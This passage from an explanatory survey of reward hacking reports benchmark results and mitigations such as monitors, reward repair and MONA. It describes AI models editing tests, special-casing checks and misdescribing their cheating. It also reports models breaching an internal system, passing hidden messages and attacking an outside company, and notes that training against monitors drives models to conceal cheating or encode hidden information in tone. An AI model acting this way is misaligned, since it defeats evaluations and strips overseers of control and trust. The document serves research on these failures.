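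GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other, but only 2.9% of the programming problems with one wrong expected value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the tests or changed what counted as equal. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, possibly because a model has to understand a task fairly well even to cheat on it.

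These rates describe tasks on which every honest solution fails. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relies less on reinforcement learning, took shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the difference, but all of the later training differs between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

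Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied attempts to cheat in tests of hacking skill, where models are allowed to break into some systems but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their attempts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

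The evidence on whether hacking grows with capability is mixed. AISI found no clear trend. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheat more, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models hacked less. These results are compatible with the experiments of Pan and his co-authors, who strengthened the optimisation of a fixed reward, because commercial models differ in their rewards and in much else. AISI concludes that training methods matter as well as capability.

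Models also cheat outside tests. Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened a review process. It found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it unclear what an evaluation has measured. METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating any gain in score from exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy. The estimate depends enormously on how one treats those runs:

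| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose that in ten attempts at long tasks a model succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The rates differ because the set of admissible solutions changes, while the model's behaviour stays the same.

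The first figure, which follows METR's usual method, estimates how much a user could expect from the model if only legitimate results have value. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the cheating runs inflates the estimate if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because this removes mainly tasks it would have failed. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The third figure includes skill at exploiting the test.

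METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Estimates of long horizons are uncertain even without cheating, because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

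### Instructions, tests and environments

The simplest restrictions leave the model as it is and change the task. Zhong and colleagues tried several on the versions of their tasks in which two tests contradict each other:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, programming problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
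| Strict instructions, software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions, software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a human, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a human, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions did not significantly change performance on the original programming problems. The option to stop slightly reduced performance on ordinary repairs, and it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

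Even the loosest instructions forbade changing the tests. The strict ones also told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A model that has to keep submitting answers to an impossible task can only fail or cheat. Permission to stop gives it a third option. This may be why these changes worked better than METR's warnings, which mostly just prohibited cheating, though the tasks were also different.

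Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding them nearly eliminated successful cheating, but models then did worse on the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to understand what the software should do. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance. This blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main strategy, which was editing the tests, but models could still write code that recognised particular tests. Allowing only one submission lowered cheating from 38% to 33% on average, but honest success also fell, from 83% to 80%.

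Thaman removed shortcuts from the environment, such as files that contained answers. The overall exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. One model that had copied the answers from a stray file did the task itself once the file was gone. The remaining risk is greater on harder tasks, where even models that almost never used exploits on the standard versions took shortcuts more often. Thaman's automatic classifier may also miss kinds of exploit that its rules don't cover.

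Fixing an environment works well if the fix covers every shortcut, but in large environments the fix often misses some. Rogero reports that when researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands. In a more serious case at OpenAI in 2026, models exploited an internal system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to take control of the system. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company then revoked the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training.

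Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. The repair had left a similar route open, so the models moved to the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Penalties for detected cheating

Developers can also use a second model to detect cheating and lower the reward when it does. This monitor can catch exploits that nobody listed in advance, but it misses some. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86–89% of the cheating on programming problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. Some models had justified their changes as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the monitors classed those changes as legitimate.

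Suppose cheating earns 1 point if it succeeds and 0 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches half of all cheating, a cheat it can't recognise earns twice as much on average as a randomly chosen one. Training therefore favours concealment. METR cites experiments in which strong optimisation against a monitor led models to evade it instead of giving up cheating. It recommends using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and correcting them. If developers trained against the monitor instead, a fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because models could be cheating less or hiding it better.

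Another method allows some reward hacking and tries to limit its side effects. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that reward hacking is permitted, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, reduced this effect. With that permission, hacking counts as following instructions. Nobody fully understands why the technique works, later research has found gaps in it, and its developers recommend using it only with other safeguards.

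### Repairing the reward

Reward repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, changes the objective itself by adding a learned correction to the designer's proxy. The judge's preferences don't fully determine this correction. Suppose the proxy gives a hack 10 points and the reference policy's behaviour 6, but the judge prefers the reference policy's behaviour. The correction could raise the 6 above 10 or lower the 10 below 6. The method is designed to favour lowering the hack's reward, because raising the other would also reward any mistakes the reference policy makes. That is what happened when the researchers used a standard learning objective instead. The design also aims to leave the proxy unchanged where it agrees with the judge. Both biases weaken as training goes on, in case the proxy was wrong in some other way.

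In the four simulated tasks, repairing the reward function increased true reward rather than reducing it for safety, so the main drawback was the need for comparisons and repeated training. The method matched or beat competing methods even when the reference policy was random. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did well, so the correction was not specific to one agent.

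Longer training on the repaired reward produced equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulations. In the insulin simulation, results eventually declined, which implies that the repaired reward still contained errors that longer training could exploit. Each main result averages only three training runs. A human judge, unlike the simulated ones, could also overlook a subtle exploit, and the method would then not correct it.

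### Short horizons with approval of each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address exploits that judges can't recognise. They concentrate on *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an early action makes a later one pay off and neither would be enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an action with the rewards that follow. It chooses actions to maximise

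r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + ...

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops everything after the first term and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r(now) + approval(now).

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. The overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome.

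In a simple simulation, an agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box, loses 0.01 for each step, and has to stop when a camera detects a box going in. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and earn almost 2 points. With a long horizon, the agent learned to do this. With a horizon of one step, blocking the camera earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it, and the agent pushed in a single box.

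The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests, although both methods used the same rewards.

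In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The model trained with MONA made the same decisions whatever the stated nationality, and scored about as well as possible without that information.

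A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model probably tended not to mention it even before this training began. When Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the model still encoded it in the tone.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write a program that lists the expected answers. MONA also gives the agent a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. In the loan task, the hacking came back when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, because the trained model learned to influence that copy through its tone. The tests with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

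MONA also gives up any good plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. A program that relied on their approval would have struggled to learn it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues think the sacrifice may become worthwhile for much more capable systems with unreliable rewards. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they would first improve the monitoring.
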